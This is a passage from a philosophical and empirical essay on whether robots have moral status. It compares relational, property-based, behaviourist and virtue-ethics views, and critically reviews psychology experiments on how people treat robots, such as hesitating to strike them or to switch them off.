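Mosakas lists partiality as a separate problem. If a fire broke out in the nursing home, a nurse with time for one more trip might have to choose between the robot seal, which half the ward adores, and a man who has no visitors, quarrels with the staff and has made no friends there in six years. If the strength of a claim depends on the strength of the relation, she should apparently save the seal. Hardly anyone would accept this, and Coeckelbergh would not either.

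He would say that affection is only one kind of relation. The man is the nurse's patient and a citizen, he belongs to a society that has long cared for the old, and he can reproach her if she leaves him behind. These relations are much richer than any the seal has, so the reply succeeds for this man. Now suppose that he is a stateless intruder whom everyone in the building and the country regards as worthless. The wider society no longer supplies the missing relation, but his claim to rescue is no weaker. A relationalist can criticise such a society for treating him badly, and Coeckelbergh insists that we should criticise societies. But it is hard to explain what is wrong with its treatment of him without mentioning that he can burn and knows that he can.

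Partiality is harder to explain on the relational view than on the properties view. A mother who pulls her own child from the water before a stranger's child thinks that both children have equal moral status and that she has an additional duty to her own. The properties view is consistent with this because it separates a being's status from the question of who owes it what. That separation is harder to maintain if the relation itself creates the status. A defender of the relational view could reply that any sufficiently human relation gives full and equal status, but would then have to explain what makes a relation sufficiently human, and the being's capacities are the natural place to look.

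The case is still compatible with the seal having some kind of status. Someone could hold that the seal has a weak claim because people on the ward are fond of it. That claim would make it wrong to throw the seal out of the window for fun, but would never outweigh a person's.

### How treatment can vary when status does not

The properties view still lets treatment vary a good deal. Müller argues that someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner, and the same applies to Müller's own pencil, a child's teddy bear or the flag of somebody's football club. He suggests the phrase "derived moral status" for such things, which is a little misleading because the reason to treat them with care is that they matter to a person.

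Beings with moral status may also have different claims on different people. Clare Palmer argues this for animals in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010). Thousands of wildebeest drowned while crossing the Mara River in 2007, and few people thought that the onlookers had a duty to pull them out. Soon afterwards, the discovery of starving horses at an English farm led to outrage and a rescue. Wildebeest and horses can both suffer, and on Palmer's account we should not harm either without good reason. But people made the horses dependent by breeding and confining them, and this creates duties to *assist* them that we do not generally have towards wild animals. On her account, our duties to animals depend heavily on context, but not on what anyone feels for them.

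Robots that could feel would resemble domestic horses more than wildebeest, because their makers would have created them and given them whatever needs they had. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, conclude that we would probably owe more to human-grade artificial intelligences than to human strangers. They start from a principle that any defender of the properties view could have proposed, that two entities deserve different consideration only if they differ in some relevant way.

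Palmer thinks that relations affect what we owe, whereas Warren thought that they affect moral status itself. Warren held that a moral theory must be reasonably consistent with the common-sense judgements that start us thinking about ethics, and Mosakas quotes this passage with approval. Warren thought that theories that base moral status on a single criterion clash with too many of these judgements, so her *Moral Status* (1997) has seven principles. Several are based on properties such as being alive, being sentient or being a moral agent. Another gives animals that belong to a community with humans a stronger status than their properties alone would, so a family's dog may have a stronger status than an equally sentient stray. Under the last, moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status, as far as this is feasible and morally permissible.

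Under that last principle, how observers regard a robot indirectly affects how it should be treated. A nurse who regards the seal as a toy would have some reason to go along with a resident who regards it as more, though never if doing so violated another patient's rights. It is unclear how much a robot without feelings could gain from Warren's principle about mixed communities, which is about strengthening an existing moral status rather than creating one.

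### Coeckelbergh's objection to adding relations

Coeckelbergh resists this kind of theory partly because he thinks it joins two incompatible pictures of society. He also objects to treating relations as properties. As Schröder reports, he sees relations as something in which we are already engaged, and which make it possible to ascribe moral status at all. Suppose someone lists facts about a dog that bear on its moral status, and writes "belongs to a human household" below "can suffer". She is treating the relation as one more fact about the dog, although her own relations with dogs, as a member of a society that keeps them, influenced what she thought worth listing.

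He is right about how people come to write such lists, but that does not rule out a relation being one of the reasons on the list. I could not judge that I owe my sister help unless I had grown up among people who had families and words for them. My reason for helping her is still that she is my sister. The background makes the judgement possible without replacing that reason.

Coeckelbergh's objection has another weakness. If relations lie behind every ascription of moral status, they also lie behind the bad ones, including the verdict that the man in the fire is worthless, so we can't use their presence to decide which ascriptions to accept. For that we need reasons of the kind Warren lists, some of which may be relational. The objection remains useful only as a warning that any such list reflects its time, which Warren could accept and revise hers accordingly.

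Mosakas denies moral status to anything without consciousness, but allows that some things have moral worth because of their relations, for instance through their symbolic value. On this view, some robots could acquire some moral worth well before any of them could feel.

### Acting without knowing

If how we should treat a robot depends entirely on whether it can feel, we need some guidance for when we cannot tell. Müller concedes that we have no proper scientific test for phenomenal consciousness, but he does not think this makes every answer equally acceptable. He thinks we should use the best scientific theory to interpret a robot's behaviour and inner structure, and that how people decide to respond to the robot is not evidence. He also denies that uncertainty always calls for caution. We cannot be certain that trees feel nothing, but he thinks this is no reason to treat them as though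 they did. Schröder mentions another of Coeckelbergh's objections, that we cannot draw sharp boundaries between kinds of entity. Müller replies that vague criteria still leave many clear cases, and he thinks present-day robots clearly lack moral status.

Torrance arranges possible artificial agents along a spectrum. At one end are laboratory-made creatures with bodies and brains much like ours, which he would consider conscious, and at the other are the simple programs of his day, which he would not. The hard cases lie between, where a machine may talk and behave like us but work quite differently inside. He proposes eleven conditions to test for, including a structure that maps onto the neural correlates of consciousness, processes by which the machine maintains itself, a childhood of some sort, signs of needs and aversions, and the ability to report on its own experience under strict experimental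 conditions. The list also includes fluent social interaction, which a relationalist might welcome, but Torrance treats it as one piece of evidence about what goes on inside the machine.

The result of such tests will usually be a probability. Mosakas argues that we can be justified in holding different degrees of belief about different beings' minds. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposes how to act on such beliefs. He argues that if the evidence gives an entity a non-negligible chance of mattering, we should give it at least some consideration now. How much depends on how likely it is to matter and how much it would matter if it did. Suppose we think there is a one in a hundred chance that Torrance's gardener can feel, and that if it can, a scolding hurts it as much as it would hurt a dog. On the simplest version of the proposal, its apparent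 distress counts for a hundredth as much as the dog's, whether its owner pities it or is indifferent.

Even a small chance that each robot can feel may matter when there are many robots. Torrance worries that artificial agents will become as widespread as smartphones. If we wrongly believe that they can feel, we may waste resources on them that people need, and if we wrongly deny it, we may cause suffering on a vast scale. If ten million robot gardeners each had a one in a hundred chance of being able to feel, their distress would weigh as much as that of a hundred thousand dogs. Sebo is willing to accept that beings with a small chance of mattering could together have a large claim on us. Others will take this as a reason to ignore very small probabilities, but they can't determine from the evidence alone which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

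On this approach, reasonable observers may still judge the same robot differently. An engineer who has taken Spot apart and a viewer who has seen thirty seconds of video have different evidence, so they may justifiably give the robot different amounts of consideration. They may still disagree after they share their evidence. Torrance expects people who think that consciousness needs a living body to give most weight to the biological conditions on his list, and people who think of it as a kind of information processing to favour the cognitive ones. The engineer and the viewer could therefore read the same test results and reach very different probabilities that the robot is conscious, but their disagreement would still be about what the robot is.

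## Two middle views: observable behaviour and the character of the person who acts

The engineer and the viewer would have less to disagree about if neither had to decide whether the robot is conscious. The philosopher John Danaher suggests judging the robot only by how it behaves. His position is close to the properties view, since he allows that moral status may depend on an inner property, but he thinks behaviour is all the evidence of it that we need. Philosophers in an older tradition, which goes back to Kant, consider the person who kicks the robot. They can therefore condemn cruelty to a robot without giving the robot any moral status.

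### Ethical behaviourism

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), Danaher argues that a robot's behaviour can be enough to give it moral status. He holds that if a robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to another entity that people widely agree has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot that same status. Sarah Porter, the founder of the World AI Summit, implied that no performance can give a machine moral status when she responded to Saudi Arabia's decision in October 2017 to grant citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face and voice. Porter joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk.

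A robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a dog if it consistently behaves like one. It must show most of the relevant cues in similar circumstances, but it need not match the dog in everything, since no two dogs behave exactly alike. If we think dogs have moral status because they can feel pain, and a robot consistently behaves as if it were in pain, we should give the robot the same moral status. Danaher says this might mean that we need an overriding moral reason to damage the robot, erase its memories or switch it off.

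Danaher calls the theory *ethical behaviourism*, and it is a claim about evidence. Nobody observes another creature's sentience, so we always infer it from what the creature does, and if behaviour were not good enough evidence we could never apply our principles to anyone. An ethical behaviourist can still agree that sentience is what ultimately gives a being its status, and need not believe that pain is only pain behaviour. Danaher applies the theory to zombies, the unfeeling imitations that Coeckelbergh in 2010 expected robots to be. He argues that we should treat a zombie that looks and acts like a person as we treat everyone else, because we could never have evidence strong enough to outweigh its behaviour. He would therefore deny that anyone could be entitled to assume, as Coeckelbergh did, that a robot feels nothing if it behaves like a person in every important respect.

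The theory is attractive because it gives all observers one standard. Suppose a robot behaves roughly like an animal, and we believe that the animal's behaviour justifies our duties to it. Danaher says we must then either accept the same duties to the robot or reconsider whether behaviour justifies our duties to the animal. An observer who feels nothing for the robot still faces this choice. The two Paro seals, one in the nursing home and one in the warehouse, would have the same status once somebody unpacked the second and turned it on. Danaher accepts that names and shared homes, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh emphasise, might be further grounds for moral status. But he cannot see why the lack of a name should count against a robot that behaved just like a human being.

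### Whether observers can share the standard

Two people who accept Danaher's principle can still disagree about which behaviours count. He says a robot need not sweat, fidget or scratch its nose, and he suggests that for humanlike robots the important behaviour is cognitive. That is sensible, but someone who thinks moral status depends on sentience will watch how the robot reacts to injury, while someone who thinks it depends on self-awareness will look for signs that the robot has a conception of itself. They may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same robot.

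Danaher does not say how long a robot has to behave consistently. He imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. The next day you see the friend running up and down the street, which shows that the limp was a pretence. A real dog tends to avoid anyone who has kicked it, and a viewer of the Spot video would have to observe the robot again later to find out whether it does the same. The more observation we require, the fewer people can judge. A resident who has lived with her seal for a year has seen far more of its behaviour than a visitor has, but she may never have tested whether that behaviour is consistent.

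The setting matters for a similar reason. A robot dog might behave like a dog in the living room, where its designers expected it to be, but do nothing doglike when its owner leaves it out in the rain. Danaher asks for further probing in such cases. In his view, the context affects how we test the robot but does not change its moral status.

He admits that some people will be unable or too lazy to check properly, and will reach conclusions that their evidence does not support. So he does not think that all observers' verdicts are equally good. But his principle also refers to what is "widely agreed", which raises the question of whose agreement is necessary. Behaving like a chicken would give a robot a claim to moral status in a society that protects chickens, but not in one that gives them no moral status.

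This is a practical difficulty, because chickens and mice are among Danaher's own examples. He considers a high threshold, on which a robot must match a competent adult human, and a low one, on which it need only match an animal with a small repertoire or a person with very severe disabilities. Several philosophers hold that it is worse to exclude a being that deserves moral concern than to include one that does not. If they are right, we should prefer the low threshold. Danaher thinks robots may cross it soon, if they have not already, though he adds that even the most sophisticated robots of the time might fall short and that only detailed inquiry could settle this. The choice between thresholds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which we cannot learn by observing robots.

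Under ethical behaviourism, therefore, observers' affection for a robot should make no difference to the status they give it, once they agree on the relevant behaviour and on the animal or person to compare the robot with. Their judgements can still vary because they can disagree about both, and about how long to observe the robot.

### Smids's robot dog

*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* examines ethical behaviourism and the relational view as the two most promising undemanding accounts of moral status. Danaher's ethical behaviourism is undemanding about evidence, and the philosopher Jilles Smids thinks it ignores some of the best evidence we have.

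Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, imagines a robot dog that wags its tail when its owner comes home, and that screams and runs away when someone kicks it. He stipulates that it is roughly equivalent to a real dog in its behaviour. When a real dog screams, the best explanation is that it is in pain. The robot's screams have two possible explanations:

1. It screams because it feels pain.
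2. It screams because its designers made it simulate pain behaviour when someone hits it.

Smids finds the second much more plausible. Nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and a designer who did know would be doing a lot of extra work without improving the robot's outward performance. What we know about the robot's construction also supports this view. A dog has nerves, a brain and an evolutionary history that overlaps with ours, so we have reason to think that its screams come from something like our own pain. The robot has none of these. Smids argues that we should take all the evidence into account, and that in this case the other evidence outweighs the behaviour. He does not claim that only biological creatures can feel, or that nothing with a designer can have moral status.

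Smids argues that Danaher cannot avoid the question of explanation by arguing from analogy alone, that is, by saying that we should treat a robot like a dog because it behaves like one. He imagines a robot that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and wags its tail like a dog when someone speaks kindly to it. This robot does not resemble any single animal closely enough for the analogy to work. But if it has the same processing capacities as a robot dog that deserves moral consideration, it presumably deserves consideration too. To reach that conclusion, we have to infer from its behaviour that it has a property that explains the behaviour, such as sentience, and from that property that it has moral status. We then need a view about which property matters, because moral status itself does not explain behaviour.

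In *What Matters for Moral Status*, mainly a reply to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, Danaher concedes that he cannot be strictly neutral about which property grounds moral status. He thinks he can still be relatively neutral, because if the property is mental, behaviour will be evidence for it, whichever property it is. He also accepts that people use other kinds of evidence, but considers them less reliable than behaviour and therefore unable to override it.

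Danaher's reason is that we understand brains only through behaviour. Nobody could work out what a brain region does from scans alone. Scientists had to observe, for instance, that people with damage to a certain region could not form long-term memories. Danaher also mentions people with congenital hydrocephalus, some of whom behave fairly normally despite lacking brain structures that most people have. It would be outrageous to doubt their moral status because of their scans.

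This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unusual insides alone cancel the evidence of behaviour, but it is less effective against Smids. Evidence that we first learned to interpret through behaviour can later correct what behaviour suggests. Doctors, for example, learned to read X-rays by comparing them with patients' injuries and complaints, but they can now use an X-ray to show that a man with a convincing limp has nothing wrong with his leg. The hydrocephalus case also avoids the problem with the robot dog, since nobody built these patients to act as if they were conscious, and their behaviour has no rival explanation.

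Danaher could also reply by pointing to his broad definition of behaviour, which includes activity in the brain. He says that anyone who considers such activity relevant may add it to what a robot has to match. By this definition, an engineer who opens the robot and traces the scream to a sound file is also observing its behaviour. Danaher can then meet Smids's objection, but his theory becomes much less convenient, because the engineer again has relevant evidence that the viewer of a video lacks.

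### The argument from cruel habits

Kant thought that animals have no moral status because they are not rational. He still condemned cruelty to them, because people who become insensitive to animal suffering are more likely to behave badly towards other people. In Kant's view, we owe the duty not to shoot a dog to human beings rather than to the dog. Many readers object that the dog's pain seems to be reason enough not to hurt it. This objection does not apply to a robot that feels nothing, so Kant's argument may work better for robots than for dogs.

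Kate Darling, a specialist in the law and ethics of robots, used an argument of this kind in 2012 when she proposed legal protection for social robots, modelled on animal cruelty laws. The proposal does not assume that robots can suffer. It would restrict what people may do even to their own robots, whereas Müller's appeal to the owner's interests leaves owners free to torment theirs. Such a law would have to consider context, because a legislature that wanted to stop people from torturing robot pets would be unlikely to want to prosecute Boston Dynamics for testing a robot's balance. It would also have to define a social robot, and Spot would be a difficult case because it was built to walk.

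The argument depends on the claim that how people treat robots affects how they treat animals and other people. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, calls it the "cruel habits" argument and compares it with arguments about violent films, video games and pornography. He calls the question of whether such fantasies shape behaviour "massively and bizarrely controversial". One camp, including many social psychologists, thinks it obvious that violent media make people more violent. The other finds little or no evidence of this and emphasises that nobody has shown an effect on national rates of violent crime.

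Even if the first camp is right, its evidence is about violence on screens. To apply it to robots, we have to assume that kicking a machine influences people at least as much as watching or playing at violence does. Darling and some roboticists believe that a robot's physical body gives it more influence than other media have. This is plausible, but it also needs evidence. Finding that people who abuse robots are more likely to hurt animals would not show that one causes the other, because people who are already cruel might enjoy both. A better study would randomly assign people to treat a robot roughly or gently for some weeks, then observe how they behaved towards someone else. The evidence Sparrow could cite in 2020 was indirect and disputed, and it does not justify confidence either that cruelty carries over from robots to people or that it does not.

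Some people claim the opposite effect, that robots offer a harmless outlet for impulses that people would otherwise act on against other people. Sparrow points out that they too believe robots can change how people behave, as do the researchers who hope to use robots in teaching. If looking after a robot pet can teach a child to look after a real one, then behaviour towards robots does sometimes carry over to living things. Cruelty may not carry over as easily as a routine of feeding and brushing, but a company that advertises robot pets as a way to teach care has weak grounds for dismissing that possibility out of hand.

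### Cruelty without kindness

Sparrow bases an objection to cruelty that does not depend on this dispute on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that evaluates actions by the character they come from. Vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts and emotions, so a person who enjoys "torturing" a robot may be showing real cruelty even if he will never harm a living thing. One of Sparrow's examples is a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. He speaks politely to the white one, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Most people will think this is racist and wrong without having to predict his future behaviour.

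One might object that a man who knows that his robot feels nothing cannot be enjoying its suffering. This objection has some force if he simply likes smashing machines, but less in the butler case, where his behaviour makes sense only because of what the robots represent to him. Sparrow goes further and holds that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical, a sweeping claim that would seem to imply that many readers of crime fiction are acting unethically. His case against cruelty to robots requires only the more modest claim that pleasure in a representation sometimes shows what a person would like to be true.

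Sparrow does not think that kindness to robots deserves praise in the same way. He imagines an owner who pats his robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats, and he finds nothing admirable in this. He gives two reasons for the asymmetry. First, he says that a hopelessly incompetent attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, whereas a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes us wonder whether the person really wanted to help. Second, virtue, unlike vice, requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes an understanding of how the world works, and a wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness.

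He makes an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal. He also allows that a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs. But on his account, the resident who knows her seal is a robot is not being kind to it when she strokes it, and her behaviour is at best morally neutral. The nurse who handles the seal gently for the resident's sake is being kind, because the resident can benefit.

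In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) replies that vice requires knowledge too, because someone who sets out to do harm has to know how to do it. This seems to confuse being vicious with succeeding in doing harm. A poisoner who puts sugar in the tea by mistake kills no one, but he is just as vicious. Coeckelbergh argues more persuasively that Sparrow requires virtuous people to know too much. A person can have a kind disposition and still be mistaken about one of a robot's or an animal's abilities. The resident may also not have any false beliefs about her seal.

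He also suggests that someone could practise kindness on a robot now to be kind to people later, as long as she knew she was practising. He has doubts about this, because he thinks it is hard to separate practising a virtue from exercising it. The suggestion also assumes that how people treat robots affects how they later treat other people, so it needs the same evidence as the argument from cruel habits.

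Sparrow regretted that he had not tested how widely people share his intuitions. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) have since tried to find out in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They recruited 165 adults in the United States, 146 of whom remained after exclusions. They randomly assigned each participant to one of ten levels of behaviour, from the least to the most morally permissible. Each participant read four short descriptions of a person dealing with a robot, then rated the person's virtue and the permissibility of the act from 1 to 10. Average virtue ratings were roughly between 2 and 5 at the worst level and between 7 and 9 at the best. A cubic curve best fitted the relation between the two measures. Wang and colleagues regard such a curve as symmetrical, so they concluded that the participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

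The result is only weak evidence against Sparrow's impression that most people share his intuitions. The conclusion depends on a scale that combines three questions about permissibility, and people's answers to them were not very consistent with one another. The scale's reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.288, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. Every cubic curve is also symmetrical about some point, so the good fit does not by itself show that praise and blame are equally strong on either side of a morally neutral act. And Sparrow's main claim is about what people *should* praise, which a survey cannot refute. The experiment does not test the argument from cruel habits either, because it measured how people judge someone else's treatment of a robot, not how they later treat anyone themselves.

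### The same kick in three settings

An engineer kicks a robot dog to test whether it will stay upright. A father kicks the same model in front of his children to make them laugh. A third man kicks his every evening while imagining that it is his neighbour's dog. Danaher would say that the robot has the same moral status in all three cases, though the engineer may have a better justification for kicking it. For someone who judges character, the differences between the three men matter most. The engineer shows no cruelty, because he is trying to make a machine that will not fall on people. The father may mean no harm, but he is teaching his children that an animal's distress is funny. The third man is rehearsing cruelty to a real dog.

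Coeckelbergh thinks that current applications of virtue ethics to robots concentrate too much on the individual. His *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing* (2021) offers a relational version that emphasises shared practices, habits and performance, and so gives weight to the body and to the passage of time. On this approach, the engineer's kick belongs to a practice of testing, with standards that his colleagues can hold him to. If he keeps kicking the robot after the test to amuse the office, he has left that practice, even if the movement is exactly the same. The father's kick is a performance before an audience that learns by imitation. The third man's habit of doing this every evening matters more than what he does on any one evening.

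On this view, observers can disagree without every reading being correct. The viewers of the Spot video who saw abuse were probably wrong about the engineers' motives, which the engineers knew better. They may have been right that the clip looked like cruelty to people who did not know why anyone would kick a robot, and a company that publishes such a clip has some responsibility for how it looks. What an action expresses in public depends partly on what others can be expected to see in it, and not only on the motive of the person who acts. The father can therefore be at fault for his joke even though his children misunderstood it.

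Coeckelbergh's 2010 complaint that kindness to robots for the sake of one's own character is hardly moral consideration still applies to much of this tradition. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2020) deny that robots can have rights, but argue that we must give them another form of moral consideration because relationships with robots offer people important opportunities to develop their character. This consideration is still not for the robot's own sake. For a robot that feels nothing, it may be the only protection we can justify. But if the third man's robot could feel, its pain would be the worst thing about his evenings, and an account that mentioned only his character would leave out that pain, as Kant's account leaves out the dog's.

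## How judgements change with the situation

In a thought experiment, a philosopher can have an engineer, a father or a man who dislikes his neighbour's dog kick the same model of robot. Psychologists have to change the situation for real people and see what they do. They have varied the story people hear about a robot, the job it does, the team it plays for and whether it objects to what is happening. Most of them record behaviour, such as a pause or a choice, instead of asking people whether they owe the robot anything for its own sake. So we also have to ask whether the participants acted for the robot's sake or for some other reason.

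### What one incident cannot prove

HitchBOT crossed Canada by accepting lifts from strangers before vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia. Two journeys are too few to show that Canadians are kinder to robots than Americans, or that people are crueler to robots in cities than on country roads, because the different outcomes could easily be due to chance. Suppose that people in both countries behave exactly alike, that one stranger in 500 would wreck the robot if given the chance, and that it meets 500 strangers on each trip. Its chance of surviving a trip is then (499/500)^500, or about 37%. The chance that it survives the first trip and not the second is about 0.37 × 0.63, or 23%.

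We can also infer little about motives from the wreckage. The vandals may have disliked robots, or they may have wanted to smash whatever they found. The drivers who picked HitchBOT up may have cared about it, or they may have wanted a good story to tell. To learn whether the place made a difference, someone would have to leave many similar robots in randomly chosen places, and comparable objects, such as suitcases, in others. Experimenters do this on a small scale when they randomly assign people to situations. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the situation is the likely cause.

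### A story and a job

The story people are told about a robot is easy to change. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, tested two stories on 101 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant watched a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy that either scuttled about or lay still. An experimenter then handed the participant a mallet and told them to hit the toy. Some participants had first read that the toy was called Frank, and that he was friendly, easily distracted and fond of playing. Others had read about a nameless "object" that had been around the laboratory for months, but had recently got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing.

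The participants who read nothing waited 3.5 seconds on average before striking. Those who had read about Frank waited 5.4 seconds, and those who had read about the nameless object waited 6.1. A story therefore seems to make people hesitate a little longer even when it doesn't give the robot a name. But the evidence is weak. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and both results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither would have passed with ordinary two-tailed tests. The effect was also clear only when the toy lay still (6.5 seconds with a story, 2.6 without), a pattern the researchers had not predicted. When the toy moved, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

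A participant may pause before striking the toy for reasons other than concern for it, such as wondering whether it is expensive. But Darling and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others waited longer than people who scored low, which suggests that at least part of the delay was emotional.

A robot's job also affects how people think of it. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, first gave 151 people in London libraries and cafés short written descriptions of robots. Some read that the robots could do jobs such as selling goods in a shop, while others read that the same robots could do things such as keeping lonely people company. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the social robots' capacity to feel at 25.9 and the commercial robots' at 13.5. Ratings of the capacity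 to think hardly differed. Robots with no stated job scored about the same as the commercial ones, so people seem to assume that a robot is there to make money unless they are told otherwise.

In the last of their four studies, the researchers examined what this meant for how people would treat the robots. They asked 110 people online to imagine that an electromagnetic shock was about to hit four robots and that the participants could shield only three. Each robot had either high or low social value (the companionship it would provide) or high or low economic value (the profits it would bring). Participants rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot on a scale from 0 to 7.

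| Robot's described value | Willingness to sacrifice it |
|---|---|
| High social value | 2.95 |
| High economic value | 3.60 |
| Low economic value | 5.45 |
| Low social value | 5.56 |

People were most protective of the robot with high social value, but being valuable at all made much more difference than the kind of value. High economic value lowered the willingness to sacrifice a robot by 1.85 points, and high social value lowered it by 2.61. These figures do not support Wang and Krumhuber's conclusion that social value gives a robot rights as a moral patient, that is, as something to which others can owe moral treatment. It is hard to believe that anyone protected a profitable robot for its own sake. At most, the difference of about three quarters of a point between the two effects might reflect concern for the robot, and even that could be concern for the lonely people who would lose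 its company. Participants did attribute more pain and sadness to the companionable robot, but the study relied entirely on a few written sentences and an imaginary accident.

### Teammates and opponents

In Wang and Krumhuber's experiments, the robots had no connection with the people judging them. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, instead put 81 psychology students into teams of two humans and two robots. The teams competed to guess the prices of items such as couches and watches. Some students had Nao robots, small humanoids that greeted them in English. Others had iRobot Creates, round wheeled machines that only beeped and had the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner. After some rounds, the computer picked the participant to give each of the eight players a blast of noise. The game was rigged, and nobody heard the loudest blasts.

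Participants gave softer blasts to teammates than to opponents, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. But they gave softer blasts to robot teammates than to human opponents. Fraune reports these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that one factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.59 for being a teammate and 0.18 for being human, so people's behaviour depended much more on which team a player was on. The gap between humans and robots was smaller with the Naos than with the wheeled machines, but the Naos did not receive reliably softer blasts overall.

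The rules of the game probably made this favouritism look larger than it was. Participants could use each noise level only once per round, and the levels rose in steps of 5 decibels, so even someone who wanted to treat all eight players alike had to give one of them a blast at least 35 decibels louder than another's. A slight preference for one's own side could therefore determine the whole order of players from quietest blast to loudest. Fraune also told participants that noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for humans. They seem to have believed this, because they rated the robots' pain close to the humans'. We can't assume that people would favour a robot teammate in the same way if they thought it felt nothing.

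Sparing a robot teammate rather than a human opponent also does not imply that the robot has higher moral status. The students may simply have been loyal, like the mother who saves her own child first, though they had much less reason to be, since they had met their robots only a few minutes earlier.

### A robot that asks to stay on

A robot can also change the situation by what it says. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, asked 85 people, nearly all of them students, to plan a week's activities with a Nao and then answer its questions about their tastes. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded by begging them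 not to and said it was scared it would not get light again.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 13 to 42. Whether the robot had been friendly or businesslike beforehand made no reliable difference to the decision.

Among the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Some gave other reasons, such as curiosity about whether it would keep talking or fear of doing something wrong. Participants knew they were being recorded on camera, and the robot's request to stay on may have led some to suspect that the experimenters wanted it left on. The plea also combined a refusal with an expression of fear, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these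 moved people.

Participants who switched the robot off took longer after a plea (10.0 seconds on average, against 4.7). The longest delays followed the businesslike conversation, at 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 after the friendly one. If the delay measured affection for the robot, it should have been longer after the friendly conversation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden outburst from a machine that had shown no feelings confused people. The times in that group also varied so widely that a few very slow participants may have raised the average. The possibility of confusion is a further reason for caution about the Hexbug results, since participants who have just read an odd story about a toy may also be puzzled for a second or two.

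Seven in ten people switched the robot off despite its plea, although this had only been suggested to them. Direct orders may have more effect. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot played the learner and participants had to give it increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human learner, even though they were visibly uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In another experiment, everyone followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. These studies used different robots and tasks, so we can't say how much of the difference between them comes from the order. They do show that people can feel for a robot while doing what they think is bad for it, so an experiment that records only the act will miss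 part of their response.

### On a screen and in the room

Most people who have an opinion about Spot have never been near it. The participants in the study by Küster and colleagues, who disagreed about whether harming Spot was wrong, also saw it only on a screen. Because none of them were in the room with the robot, we can't separate the effect of the video from the effect of the robot and the kick. Küster and colleagues also note that people may anthropomorphise a robot more when someone abuses it. If so, reactions to a clip of a kick are poor evidence of how people regard robots the rest of the time.

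One advantage of online reactions is that nobody writes them to please an experimenter. Tolj, Neef and Bruno note that most findings about sympathy for abused robots come from laboratory studies with short videos and student participants, so they analysed the sentiment of 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people abusing robots shaped like animals, humans and carts. A collection this large can reveal patterns that a sample of 85 students would miss. But people who comment are not typical of those who watch, and a negative comment may express anger at the abuse, the company or another commenter.

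Being in the same room as a robot may affect how people judge it. Darling and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a robot as a social partner when it was physically present than when it appeared on a screen. But people can see a robot this way without treating it considerately, as an experiment published in January 2026 found.

In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) used a task that psychologists developed to study how people treat each other. (This is the psychologist Barbara Müller, not the philosopher Müller.) Suppose you can take one of three pens, two blue and one black, and someone else will choose after you. If you take the black one, the other person can have only blue, but if you take a blue one, they can still choose either colour. Psychologists count how often people leave a choice, and call this considerateness *social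 mindfulness*.

Thirty-two people, most of them young women, kept a small robot called Cozmo at home for three days and spent at least 20 minutes a day with it. Cozmo can recognise faces, display emotions and play games. Before first playing with it and again at the end, participants did a task in which they chose an object, such as a pen, knowing whether Cozmo or nobody would choose next. On the first day they were no more considerate when Cozmo was to choose next than when nobody was. This had not changed after three days, although by then they found Cozmo more humanlike. The study was too small to reliably detect small effects, and three days is a short time to get to know a robot. Participants may also simply have seen no reason to be considerate, because Cozmo has no use for a pen.

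### How the answer depends on the question

Nientimp and colleagues summarise two earlier results from Sari Nijssen, a co-author of the Cozmo study, that seem to conflict. In 2019 Nijssen and other colleagues gave people dilemmas in which they could save a robot by sacrificing a group of humans. The more humanlike a robot seemed to participants, the more likely they were to save it, though the number who did so may still have been small. In 2021 they used the task with the pens. Emphasising a human partner's feelings and intentions affected how considerate participants were, but describing a robot in the same way did not. A robot's apparent humanity therefore appeared to affect decisions about lives but not decisions about pens.

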